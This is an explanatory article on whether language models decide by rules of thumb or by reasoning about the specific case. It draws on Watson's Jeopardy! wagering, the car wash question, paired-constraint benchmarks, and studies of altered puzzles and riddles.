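# Rules of Thumb and Case-by-Case Reasoning in Language Model Decisions

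## How a rule of thumb differs from reasoning about the case

A heuristic, or rule of thumb, is a rule that picks an action from one or a few features of a problem and ignores the other details. Situation-specific reasoning produces a decision that changes when a decisive detail of the case changes, but not when an irrelevant one does. People and language models do both. Researchers want to know which of the two a model is doing because a rule that suits most cases can produce a bad recommendation in a particular case, and that recommendation will sound just as confident as a good one. They also want to know whether models take the details into account more when the stakes are higher.

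A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, which its developers adjust by having the program predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. It writes its answers one fragment at a time, and each fragment becomes part of the input for the next. Many models now write out some working before they answer, which researchers call the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The trace helps because the model can use intermediate results it has already written. For example, once it has written that twice 9,000 is 18,000, it can use 18,000 in the next step. But the trace is also generated text, and the final decision may not be based on it.

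Models can reason through new problems. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) announced that the company's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. Nobody had proved it before, so the models had no stored proof to recall. But a model that can prove an open conjecture may still answer an everyday question out of something like habit, so we need to explain when models reason like this.

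### Three ways to arrive at a bet

A model can reach a decision by recalling an answer from its training text, which contains so many questions and answers that the same question, or a similar one, may be among them. It can also apply a general rule in response to a cue, meaning a prominent feature of the problem. Or it can reason from the details of the case.

The final wager in the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* illustrates the difference well because the arithmetic is easy and the usual rule is well known. Three contestants enter the last round with their winnings so far. Each secretly bets any part of that money on one last clue, knowing only its category. A right answer adds the bet to the contestant's score, a wrong one subtracts it, and the highest total wins.

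If the leader has 20,000 and the nearest rival has 12,000, the rival can at most double to 24,000. The leader therefore makes a covering bet of 4,001, so that a right answer brings the total to 24,001, which no rival can reach. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2013) gives the covering bet as 2B − A + 1, where A is the leader's score and B is the rival's.

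If the rival has 9,000 instead, doubling gets them only to 18,000, so the leader is certain to win with any bet below 2,000, even after missing the clue. The covering formula gives −1,999, which isn't a possible bet. A leader who repeats the 4,001 from last time and misses the clue falls to 15,999 and loses to a rival who doubled up. The same can happen to a leader who remembers only that leaders are supposed to bet a few thousand.

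The trickiest case is in between, when the rival has exactly 10,000. The formula then gives a bet of one dollar, which is legal and looks harmless but can lose the game. The rival can reach 20,000, and a leader who bets the dollar and misses ends on 19,999. A leader who bets nothing keeps 20,000 and at least ties, and under the show's 2013 rules, players who tied for first in a regular episode both counted as winners.

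Rules can be flexible too, which blurs the line between following a rule and reasoning about the case. Someone who has learned "cover, unless the rival has half your score or less" is still following a rule, and will get all three of these cases right. With enough conditions, a rulebook behaves just like reasoning in the cases its writer foresaw. It therefore makes sense to define situation-specific reasoning by how decisions change with the facts, because researchers can observe that but mostly can't observe whether a model reasoned in some deeper sense.

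### A machine that computed its wagers

IBM's Watson, which played two of Jeopardy!'s greatest champions in February 2011, took the third approach very literally. Watson was a question-answering system built from many specialised parts, not a language model of the present kind, but its designers documented its betting in unusual detail.

For the final wager, Watson used the category title to estimate its chance of answering correctly. It then calculated the probability of each of the eight combinations of right and wrong answers among the three players, and drew about 10,000 samples of bets from a statistical model of past contestants' bets. It scored every legal bet against those samples and chose the one with the best chance of winning.

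That procedure leads to covering when the scores favour it, but it contains no instruction to cover. Suppose the rival has 14,000 against the leader's 20,000. A leader who covers must bet 8,001, and drops to 11,999 after a wrong answer. A rival who expects this can bet 2,000 or less and win whenever the leader misses, even if the rival misses too. The leader can respond by betting just under 4,000, which is certain to beat that cautious rival but loses to one who bets everything and gets the clue right. The better choice depends on how likely each player is to know the answer and on how the rival will probably bet, and Watson's calculation included both.

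Earlier in the game, Watson also had to bet on Daily Doubles, clues that only the player who uncovers them may answer. These bets allow a cleaner comparison with rules of thumb. Watson first used sensible rules for adding to a lead or catching up without falling below important scores, but they produced the same bet however confident Watson was. With these rules, Watson won 61% of simulated games. Tesauro and colleagues replaced them with a calculation that used the state of the game but assumed a fixed level of confidence, which raised the win rate to 64%. Using Watson's actual confidence on each clue raised it to 67%. Half of the improvement therefore came from taking confidence into account. In one practice game, the best bet ranged from $5 at 45% confidence to Watson's whole $11,000 at 85%.

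The calculation rests on expected value, the average payoff of a gamble with each outcome weighted by its probability. Watson's payoff was its chance of winning the game, so the value of a bet was

p × V(score + bet) + (1 − p) × V(score − bet),

where p is the chance of a right answer and V is the chance of winning from the resulting score. Tesauro and colleagues apply this to a human contestant from an old episode who had 10,400, against opponents with 11,400 and 9,400, and who bet only 1,000. They suspect that the contestant had at least a 70% chance of knowing the answer. At 70%, the small bet gives 0.7 × 39% + 0.3 × 31%, or a 36.6% chance of winning the game. Betting everything gives 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 3%, or 49.9%. The contestant gave up about 13 percentage points, answered correctly, and went on to win anyway.

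### Why rules of thumb are often sensible

Watson's record is also a decent argument for heuristics. Tesauro and colleagues took 2,092 past final rounds in which the leader could still lose and replaced the human bets with Watson's. The human leaders had won 65.3% of the time. A version of Watson that always covered when leading won 67.0%, and the full calculation won 67.9%, a further gain that fell just short of statistical significance. So for a leader, the rule that every contestant knows works nearly as well as thousands of simulated bets. Watson's bets helped players in second place more, raising their win rate from 28.2% to 34.4%. That fits Tesauro and colleagues' impression from the historical wagers that many contestants learn little about final betting beyond the leader's covering rule.

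Rules had practical advantages too. The full calculation was at first too slow for live play, but the IBM team found that a fairly simple set of betting rules mostly matched its results, so Watson used those rules in its first series of practice games. The team also had Watson cover when the calculation preferred the small, tricky bet, partly because that preference depended on guesses about human behaviour that might be wrong. Situations that called for the tricky bet came up in five games of the series, and the rival didn't make the move it was meant to counter in any of them. A simple rule may do better than a calculation when the numbers that go into the calculation are unreliable.

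The general case for heuristics goes back at least to the 1950s, when the economist Herbert Simon argued that people have to act in environments too complex for them to work through in full, and that shortcuts let them do it. He called this bounded rationality. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later championed "fast and frugal" heuristics, which use little information and do well because they suit the setting in which people use them. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman are better known for the opposite emphasis, on the predictable errors that shortcuts cause. Mukherjee and Chang (2024), in *Heuristic Reasoning in AI*, note that this second tradition assumes a better decision was within reach. If nobody could have done the full analysis, the shortcut should be compared with guessing.

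So the mistake is to keep following a rule where it no longer works, and experts make it as well as novices. In one of Watson's practice games against former champions, the last clue before the final round was worth 2,000. Watson answered first, got it wrong and fell to 23,200. The champion in second place had 12,800, more than half of Watson's score, so he only had to keep quiet to stay in contention. He tried to answer, which is a good habit for most of the game, but got it wrong and dropped to 10,800, too low to catch up. According to the IBM team's analysis, a right answer would not have improved his chances in the final.

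Mukherjee and Chang distinguish two ways a language model might pick up rules like these. Training could teach it when a shortcut is good enough, so that it reasons more fully when a problem contains signs that precision matters, which they call instrumental use. Or the model could absorb shortcuts from human writing and reproduce them whether or not they suit the problem, which they call mimetic absorption. If the first account is right, a model should work more carefully on a question about a million dollars than on one about ten, whereas the second gives no reason to expect a difference.

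### Why a correct answer settles so little

A model that answers 4,001 to the question about 20,000 against 12,000 could have reached that number in three ways. It may have seen those exact numbers in its training text, applied the covering rule without considering whether it fits, or compared the scores that each player could reach.

Mukherjee and Chang encountered a real example of this with a famous puzzle by Tversky and Kahneman. People read about Linda, who is outspoken and cares about social justice, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Mukherjee and Chang changed Linda's name and gave the puzzle to a model 100 times, and the model made no errors.

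They then wrote new problems with the same logic. The model read a short paragraph about some interest, with the writer's name, and had to say whether the writer was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have both the occupation and the interest. It chose both in 73% of trials, although having both cannot be more likely than having the occupation. When they instead described two such people and asked which was more likely to have written the paragraph, the model chose the one with both in 96% of trials.

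One could object that the new questions are ambiguous. "A nurse", placed next to "a nurse who loves astronomy", might suggest a nurse who doesn't. But the Linda puzzle has the same ambiguity, and it caused the model no trouble. More telling is what happened when Mukherjee and Chang reminded the model that anyone who fits the second description also fits the first: it changed its answer to the correct one. So it could apply the principle, and the unfamiliar wording had failed to bring it out. The perfect score on Linda probably reflected recognition of the puzzle, or a rule tied to that particular format, and no number of further Linda questions would have exposed this. (The experiment dates from early 2024 at the latest, so the error rates themselves say little about the strongest models of December 2026.)

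To separate the three ways of deciding, researchers have to look at how answers move as the problem changes, or at what else the model does besides answering. They have several options:

- Change one decisive fact and keep everything else, as with the rival who has 9,000 instead of 12,000. Sometimes the decisive fact is a hidden constraint, an unstated fact that rules out the action the cue suggests, as when someone asks whether to walk to a nearby car wash and the car has to be there too.
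- Alter a well-known puzzle so that its well-known answer becomes wrong. A model that relies on recall will tend to give the old answer.
- Offer gambles with known expected values, then raise the sums and see whether the choices change in a way that the sums justify.
- Penalise wrong answers and let the model abstain, which means declining to answer. A model that takes the penalty into account should abstain more as it grows.
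- Have the model bet repeatedly from a running balance. A single bet can look reasonable by luck, while a fixed habit shows up over a few dozen.
- Use games such as poker, where researchers can score each decision against very strong play.
- Compare the reasoning trace with the choice that follows it. If a model correctly works out that the rival can reach only 18,000 and then bets 4,001 anyway, its working did not determine its bet.

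## Experiments that change one decisive fact

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon asked four leading chatbots, in one line, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking. That is good advice for most trips of 50 metres, but here the short-distance cue conflicts with the unstated constraint that the car must be at the car wash.

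Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models through Opper, a company that sells access to many models through a single service. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first try, 42 chose walking. Wunderlich then asked every model ten times, and five chose driving every time while 33 never did. The polling firm Rapidata showed the question to 10,000 people with the same two options, and 71.5% said drive.

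A model can answer "drive" without taking the car into account. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, chose driving on the first try, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes more pollution than a 50-metre drive. In the ten later runs, it gave much the same argument but concluded each time that the user should walk. A model might also be right by accident for more ordinary reasons, such as favouring driving in general, picking the more laborious option whenever a question looks like a trick, or reproducing the answer from the many web pages that now discuss it.

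### Scoring pairs of questions

Researchers can avoid this problem by asking the question twice and changing only the decisive fact. If the user is going to the car wash to collect a gift card rather than to wash the car, they don't need the car there, and walking is the better choice. A model that outputs "drive" both times has not responded to the constraint, even though its answer to the original question is correct.

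Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, built their study around such pairs. They measure selectivity, which compares how often a model chooses the constrained action (the one that the constraint requires, here driving) in the two versions:

S = p(constrained action when the constraint holds) − p(same action when the constraint is absent).

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the constrained action 92% of the time when the constraint held and 31% of the time when it didn't, so its selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. A perfect score is 1. A model that always answers "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0, as does one that always answers "walk" or one that answers at random.

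Balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions, gives the same information. GPT-5.4 was right 92% of the time with the constraint and 69% without it, so its balanced accuracy was 0.805. In general, balanced accuracy equals (1 + S)/2, so a model that ignores the constraint scores 0.5.

The two probabilities also distinguish two kinds of error. A model can miss a constraint, following the cue when the constraint holds, or over-apply it, acting as though it holds when it doesn't. Testing only the original car wash question reveals the misses but makes a model that over-applies the constraint appear to reason well.

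### What happens as the car wash moves away

Li and colleagues began with seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This let them read off the probabilities that a model gives to the words "walk" and "drive" before it has written anything. They summarised these as a score,

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

which is zero when the model is evenly split and positive when it favours walking. Six of the seven favoured walking to the car wash in all six phrasings of the question. The smallest, Qwen3-4B from the Chinese company Alibaba, had an average score of 13.8, or odds of about a million to one for the wrong answer. Only GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, favoured driving, and it did so in all six phrasings.

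Li and colleagues then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to get coffee. Distance should decide the coffee trip but is irrelevant to the car wash. If a model uses the constraint, its coffee curve should shift from walking to driving as the distance grows, while its car wash curve should stay flat on the driving side. If it uses only distance, the two curves should be the same.

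None of the car wash curves was flat. Each had nearly the same shape as that model's coffee curve, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, but was somewhat lower. Qwen3-14B, for example, began to favour driving at 3 kilometres for the coffee shop but at 500 metres for the car wash. The models thus treated the purpose of the trip as one more reason to drive, which a short enough distance could outweigh, when it should have ruled out walking.

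GPT-OSS-120B's correct answer is less impressive than it looks, because it came mainly from a weaker initial preference for walking. Changing the errand from coffee to a car wash moved its score towards driving by 2.5 on average. The same change moved Qwen3.5-27B's score by 2.4 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B's by 2.0, but both of those models got the question wrong. For a coffee shop 10 metres away, GPT-OSS-120B favoured walking by only 0.9, whereas the other six models favoured it by between 4.6 and 26.7, so a modest shift was enough to change GPT-OSS-120B's answer to driving.

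A sloping curve isn't necessarily a mistake. A sensible person might be more certain about driving 100 kilometres than about driving 10 metres, even with a dirty car. GPT-OSS-120B also favoured driving at every distance, so I wouldn't read too much into the shape of its curve alone. But its preference for driving was fragile. In Wunderlich's test, where it had to write out a reason, it chose driving in one run out of ten.

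Models followed the constraint more clearly in some other sweeps. When Li and colleagues varied the price of a cheaper venue that couldn't provide the service, five of six models always chose the venue that could. When they varied how far someone had to take a large purchase to get it home, four of six never recommended carrying it. Two more sweeps, on time saved and on how car-related a shop's name sounded, don't support a conclusion because their control questions or answers were too doubtful.

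Li and colleagues also changed the distance and the purpose separately to see which affected the score more. An early version of the paper reported that distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as purpose. The latest version reports ratios as low as 0.5 for some models and replacement phrases, and treats the comparison only as a rough ranking.

### Five hundred prompts, and where the errors are

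A failure with car washes might be a quirk of one question. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 500 prompts that combine four kinds of cue (a place is close, a method is fast, an option is cheap, a name sounds right) with five kinds of constraint, and gave them to 14 models, ten times each. In the prompts where a constraint held, average accuracy depended heavily on its kind:

| What the cue leads a model to overlook | Example | Accuracy |
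|---|---|---|
| An object must be present | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| A step or time window | The store is closed | 81.7% |
| What a service offers | A gas station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| What a method can do | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| A precondition | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |

The viral question thus comes from the hardest group, so it makes models look worse at handling hidden constraints than they generally are. Models' scores varied widely in that group too, from 29.4% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

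Li and colleagues wrote three versions of each of 19 scenarios, with a strong, a medium and a weak cue, such as a car wash 50 metres, ten minutes' walk or two miles away. The right answer was the same in all three, but accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strong cue to 76.1% with the medium cue and 84.3% with the weak one, which is direct evidence of a heuristic.

The 500 prompts also included rewrites without the constraint, and average accuracy was lower on these (73.9%) than on the originals (84.2%). The pairs can't show why, because the two versions differ in too many other ways. One rewrite replaces washing the car before a road trip with collecting a gift card for a friend's birthday, and the two versions of a scenario differ in length by ten words on average. The answers were also graded by a model, which affected the results.

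### One hundred pairs that people checked

For the last and strictest of the three designs, Li and colleagues rebuilt the scenarios so that one small edit removes the constraint. The edit changes the length by at most two words and must reverse the action people prefer. Five people rated each version, and at least four had to agree on the answer. No rater saw two versions of the same scenario in one round, and two auditors checked that only the intended fact had changed.

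Li and colleagues went through 141 candidates to get 100 pairs, and the main car wash scenario from the 500 prompts was among those that failed. Some constraints turned out to be debatable, since many jewellers do replace watch batteries and household bleach can chlorinate a pool. They also dropped several high-stakes medical scenarios because the constraint was uncertain, so the test can't show whether models take more care when more is at stake.

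In July 2026, ten models answered each version seven times, choosing between two options. A program, rather than a grader model, read the choices. The table gives the probability of choosing the constrained action, with the human raters for comparison. The last column covers only the 16 scenarios where an object must be present, in the version where the constraint holds.

| | Constraint holds | Constraint absent | Selectivity | Object must be present |
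|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 | 0.60 |
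| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 0.28 |

All ten models acted on absent constraints more often than they missed real ones. The clearest case is Claude Opus 4.6, which never missed a real constraint but acted on absent ones 18% of the time. A test without the second version would have given it a perfect score. Including the second version also moves DeepSeek R1 from fifth to second in the ranking.

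Models again missed constraints mostly where an object must be present. GPT-5.4 chose the constrained action every time for the other four kinds of constraint, but only 47% of the time for this one. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models chose driving 46% of the time on average. Over-application was spread much more evenly, at 19% to 28% for each kind of constraint. A general preference for the more laborious option can't explain both patterns, since it would have helped GPT-5.4 with the tyres.

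When a model is unsure whether a constraint holds, applying it can be the better policy because the mistake may be less serious. Someone who drives to collect a gift card wastes a little fuel, while someone who walks to the car wash has to go back for the car. The human raters also leaned towards the safer error. Selectivity counts both errors equally, so it gives no credit for this caution. But the edits left people in little doubt about the answer, and most of the models over-applied constraints much more often than people did.

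DeepSeek V4 Pro's usual answer switched correctly in 88 of the 100 pairs, and in the other 12 the model over-applied the constraint. Its selectivity was 0.009 higher than the raters'. The comparison if anything favours the raters, because Li and colleagues kept only scenarios on which those same people had largely agreed. The lead is too small to show that the model is better than people at this, but the result does show that at least one model of mid-2026 could adjust its choice to an unstated fact about as reliably as people do on short everyday questions.

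Some features of the test could make models look better or worse than they are. The forced choice rules out the answer a helpful adviser might give, which is to drive if the car needs washing and otherwise walk. The models ran at their providers' default reasoning settings, and Li and colleagues didn't test whether more reasoning would help. The viral question may also have been in the models' training data. Using pairs of questions partly guards against this, because a model that has only memorised "drive to the car wash" will give that answer in both versions and gain no selectivity. All ten models are older than the strongest ones of December 2026.

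### Whether a better prompt fixes it

Many people responded to the car wash question by looking for a prompt that gets it right. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never chose driving when given only the question. Telling it to work through the situation, task, action and result before answering raised its score to 85% over 20 trials. Giving it details such as the car's model and where it was parked raised the score to only 30%, so the order of its reasoning seemed to matter more than extra facts.

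The improvement doesn't always carry over to realistic prompts. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same instructions got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the right answer in all 100 trials when they stood alone. When they were placed inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in products, they worked in none of 20 trials with one and six of 20 with the other. Both studies also scored only one question, and its answer is always "drive", so their results don't show whether a prompt makes a model consider the car or just makes it say "drive" more often.

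Li and colleagues tested three prompts on four models, using both versions of the 100 pairs. One prompt told the model to think step by step, another to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and the third to break the goal into steps or resources. Of the twelve comparisons between prompts and models, six gave negative estimates. The only improvement that held up after correction for the number of tests was a 0.041 rise in DeepSeek R1's selectivity when it was told to break down the goal. Listing conditions left GPT-5.4's accuracy almost unchanged when the constraint held, but made the model wrongly apply absent constraints 5 percentage points more often.

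A fourth prompt, outside the planned twelve, told the model to imagine that the most salient resource or place was unavailable. This cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, even though the prompt nearly describes the test itself. Almost all of the drop occurred because the model began to apply constraints that weren't there.

Stating the constraint outright helped more. Compared with adding an irrelevant clause of similar length, it raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 0.16 and GPT-OSS-120B's by 0.12. Those models could use the fact once the prompt stated it, much as the model in Mukherjee and Chang's experiment corrected itself after a reminder. But this remedy requires the user to know which fact the model will overlook.

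The prompt that lists conditions had looked much better on the earlier 500 prompts, where it raised GPT-5.4's score from 65.8% to 74.8% and Llama 4 Scout's from 51.2% to 57.8%. These scores count a prompt as correct only if all ten answers were correct. For Llama, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 57.0% where the constraint held and rose from 28.4% to 58.2% where it didn't. Li and colleagues conclude that the higher total made the prompt look like a fix when it had made the model worse at noticing constraints. That is true, but the average of the two rates still rose by about ten points, so the prompt may have corrected some of Llama's over-application. GPT-5.4 improved on both versions. The two tests differ in their pairs, answer format and scoring, and Li and colleagues say they can't attribute the disagreement to any one of these.

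Scoring needs particular scrutiny. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers from the 100 pairs, all with known correct grades. It made no mistakes when it saw only the question, the correct answer and the response. They then added a description of the constraint from the original version, as a researcher might do to avoid writing two sets of instructions. On the versions without the constraint, the grader marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong because it over-applied the constraint, as the models being graded had done.

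*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), from the same group, tested 14 models on an earlier set of scenarios, with data from May 2026 and a model as the only grader. It found that prompts to reason step by step greatly increased over-application, by 40 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 47 for GPT-5.4. In the later test, where a program read the choices, the same kind of prompt changed over-application by about 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6 and less than 1 point for GPT-5.4.

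The May study also found that turning on the models' extended thinking reduced accuracy to 22% or less when the constraint was absent. One of its accuracies for Claude Opus 4.6 is −0.02, which is impossible, so at least part of that analysis contains an error. The two studies used different scenarios, and nobody has shown that the grader caused the whole gap. Still, the later figures are more trustworthy, and they suggest that step-by-step prompts do little to make models more or less selective.

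### Newer models and impossible tasks

Most of the evidence on later models again comes from single questions. In one later poll, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 models chose walking and 12 chose driving, even though the question had been famous for some time. In another, Opper recorded Claude Fable 5 choosing to drive and calling the question "a fun little logic trap". Driving is the right answer, but the model could have made that remark whether it had worked out the trap or seen it before. Another model in that poll gave a more informative reply, recommending driving but adding that walking would make sense for checking prices or making a booking, effectively answering both versions of the pair.

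*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 1,145 tasks that can't be done as described. A user might plan to carry water in a slotted spoon and include numbers that invite a calculation. The model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't then supply a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 54.8% of the tasks, and GPT-5.5 passed 45.5%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored highest on the 100 pairs, passed only 14.4%.

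These rates don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, since Wu and colleagues revised and selected the tasks to make a strong model fail. Every task is also a trap, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. DeepSeek V4 Pro's low score is partly due to the 33.2% of tasks in which it recognised the problem and supplied the plan anyway. A model can make that mistake when people ask for open-ended help, because it can recommend driving and still explain how to walk, but not when it has to choose between the two.

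## Experiments that alter well-known puzzles and medical cases

When chatbots first got the car wash question wrong, they were following a general rule about short trips. They can't have been repeating an answer they had seen, because the question was new. A model can also go wrong by recalling the solution to a particular problem. To test for this, researchers alter well-known puzzles so that the published answer becomes wrong.

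In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited 97 famous puzzles, changing each only as much as needed to make it trivial. In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The solver must determine whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

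The 45 chameleons can't all become one colour. Each meeting lowers two of the colour counts by 1 and raises the third by 2. Both changes have the same effect on a count's remainder after division by 3, so the differences between the three remainders, modulo 3, never change. The remainders start as 1, 0 and 2, so they always stay different from each other. If all the chameleons were one colour, the counts would be 45, 0 and 0, and the remainders would be equal.

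Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15, which makes the numbers of purple and yellow chameleons equal. The two groups can pair off and all turn maroon, so the answer is yes. Models that did well on the famous puzzles did poorly on the easier versions, often because they reused steps from the solutions to the originals.

A wrong answer might also mean that the model can't handle the logic. Malek and colleagues therefore rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles in new settings. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever two fans of different teams meet, both switch to the third team. The models, which dated from 2024 and the first half of 2025, all did better on these versions than on the ones that resembled the famous puzzles.

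So familiarity with the original puzzle caused some of the errors, and could have done so in two ways. A model may reproduce the old solution without registering the new number, or it may treat the new number as the user's mistake and answer the original question.

### Altered puzzles that look like misprints

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, altered 25 classic puzzles in 149 ways and tested eleven models. In one of the classic puzzles, an ant stands on each corner of a triangle. Each ant picks a direction at random and walks along the edge, and the solver must find the probability that two collide head-on. Three ants with two choices each give eight equally likely patterns. The ants avoid a collision only if all go clockwise or all anticlockwise, which is two of the eight patterns, so the probability of a collision is 3/4.

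In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction". They follow one another round the triangle and never collide, so the probability of a collision is 0. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4. Two of them went through the eight patterns as if nothing had changed. The third wrote that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". That reading is understandable, because a random choice needs more than one option, and a person might well suspect a typing error.

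OpenAI's o3 did best on the altered puzzles, with 59.7% correct, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 with 54.4%. GPT-4o scored 29.5%, and five small open-weight models scored between 22.1% and 49.7%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues write that models are nearly perfect on the original puzzles and worse than people on the altered ones, but they give no figures for either claim, so the size of the drop is unknown.

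Some of their intended answers are also debatable. In another classic, a condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of armed killers and a room of lions that haven't eaten in three years. He should choose the lions, which have starved to death. The altered puzzle changes three years to three days, and the intended answer is the first room, because its fires are now in a fireplace. But the puzzle describes the room as "full of" fireplace and raging fires, which doesn't sound safe. Even so, all three models gave reasoning that fits only the original three years. They chose the lions on the grounds that three days without food would have left the animals dead or too weak to be dangerous.

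*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the misprint explanation directly, using 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese, mostly at primary school level. In one original, two cars set off towards each other from cities 300 km apart, and the solver works out when they will meet. In the altered version, they drive in opposite directions and never meet. The 23 models tested scored an average of 52.0 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals.

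Yan and colleagues then added an instruction stating that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and that the model should follow their literal meaning. Scores on the altered problems were still 46.9 points lower on average than on the originals, so the instruction closed only about a tenth of the gap. It helped OpenAI's o1 most, raising its score from 29.9% to 41.0%. This test may underestimate how much of the gap came from models treating the changes as misprints, because 32 of the altered problems have no solution, and a model told that a problem is correct might conclude that it must have an answer. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried a longer prompt that banned memorised solutions and unstated "standard" interpretations. It raised the five open-weight models' scores by 5 to 10 points.

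Some alterations are also hard to mistake for an error in the question. The Fibonacci puzzle is to calculate how many rabbits will descend from one breeding pair. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version in which the pair is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A model without a reasoning trace answered correctly. A reasoning model rejected the literal reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and answered with the usual Fibonacci growth.

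Guessing what a user meant can be helpful, because someone who mistypes a famous puzzle probably wants the famous answer. But a model may change the facts without mentioning it, as two of the three models did in the ant puzzle. A user whose case really was unusual would then get confident advice about a different one.

The evidence on whether more reasoning helps is mixed. In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' test, o3 solved 48 altered puzzles that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved three that o3 missed, but the two models differ in more than whether they reason before answering. Yan and colleagues tested two models with and without extended thinking. On the altered problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25.1% with it and 26.8% without it, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 23.8% with it and 21.4% without it.

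### Riddles with the trick taken out

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, gave the same questions to newer models and to people. In one riddle, two fathers and two sons go fishing and catch three fish, and one father says that this is enough for one each. The solution is that they are three people, a grandfather, his son and his grandson. Fascendini and colleagues changed the three fish to four, which removes the puzzle, since two fathers and two sons would normally be four people. A model that still gives the original answer accounts for only three of the four fish.

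They made 30 such pairs and asked each of nine models every question ten times, requesting one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. None of the models ran in thinking mode. One hundred adults each answered three genuine riddles and three altered ones, with no time limit. The models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while people scored 50.5% on the genuine riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones.

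| | Genuine riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Genuine riddles recalled almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
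| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | – |

These scores give credit for any answer that makes logical sense, so a model sometimes gets credit for recalling the original answer. In another riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no special explanation. The scoring still accepts the answer that his horse is called Sunday, since he could ride a horse with that name on a Monday.

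People looked for a trick in 11.6% of their answers to altered riddles, compared with 49.7% for the models. "How is this possible?" is arguably a strange question to ask about four people with four fish, and it may suggest a trick. But people and models read the same wording, so the wording alone doesn't explain the difference.

People also got about a fifth of the altered riddles wrong. The comparison favours them in one respect, because Fascendini and colleagues left out eight answers from participants who already knew the riddle, and those are the people who could have made the models' mistake. The human scores show that people can find the answers to the altered questions, but not how someone who had known the fishing riddle since childhood would do.

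It would be natural to expect stronger models to fail less. Yan and colleagues did find that models with higher scores on the original problems tended to have higher scores on the altered ones. With the riddles, however, the three models that were worst on the originals came second, third and fourth on the altered versions. GPT-5.4 did no better than the older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6, which had fairly high selectivity on Li and colleagues' 100 everyday pairs, came last on the altered riddles. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was strong on both kinds, and it beat the human average on the altered ones. (All nine models are older than the strongest ones of December 2026.)

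### Whether the models had seen the answers

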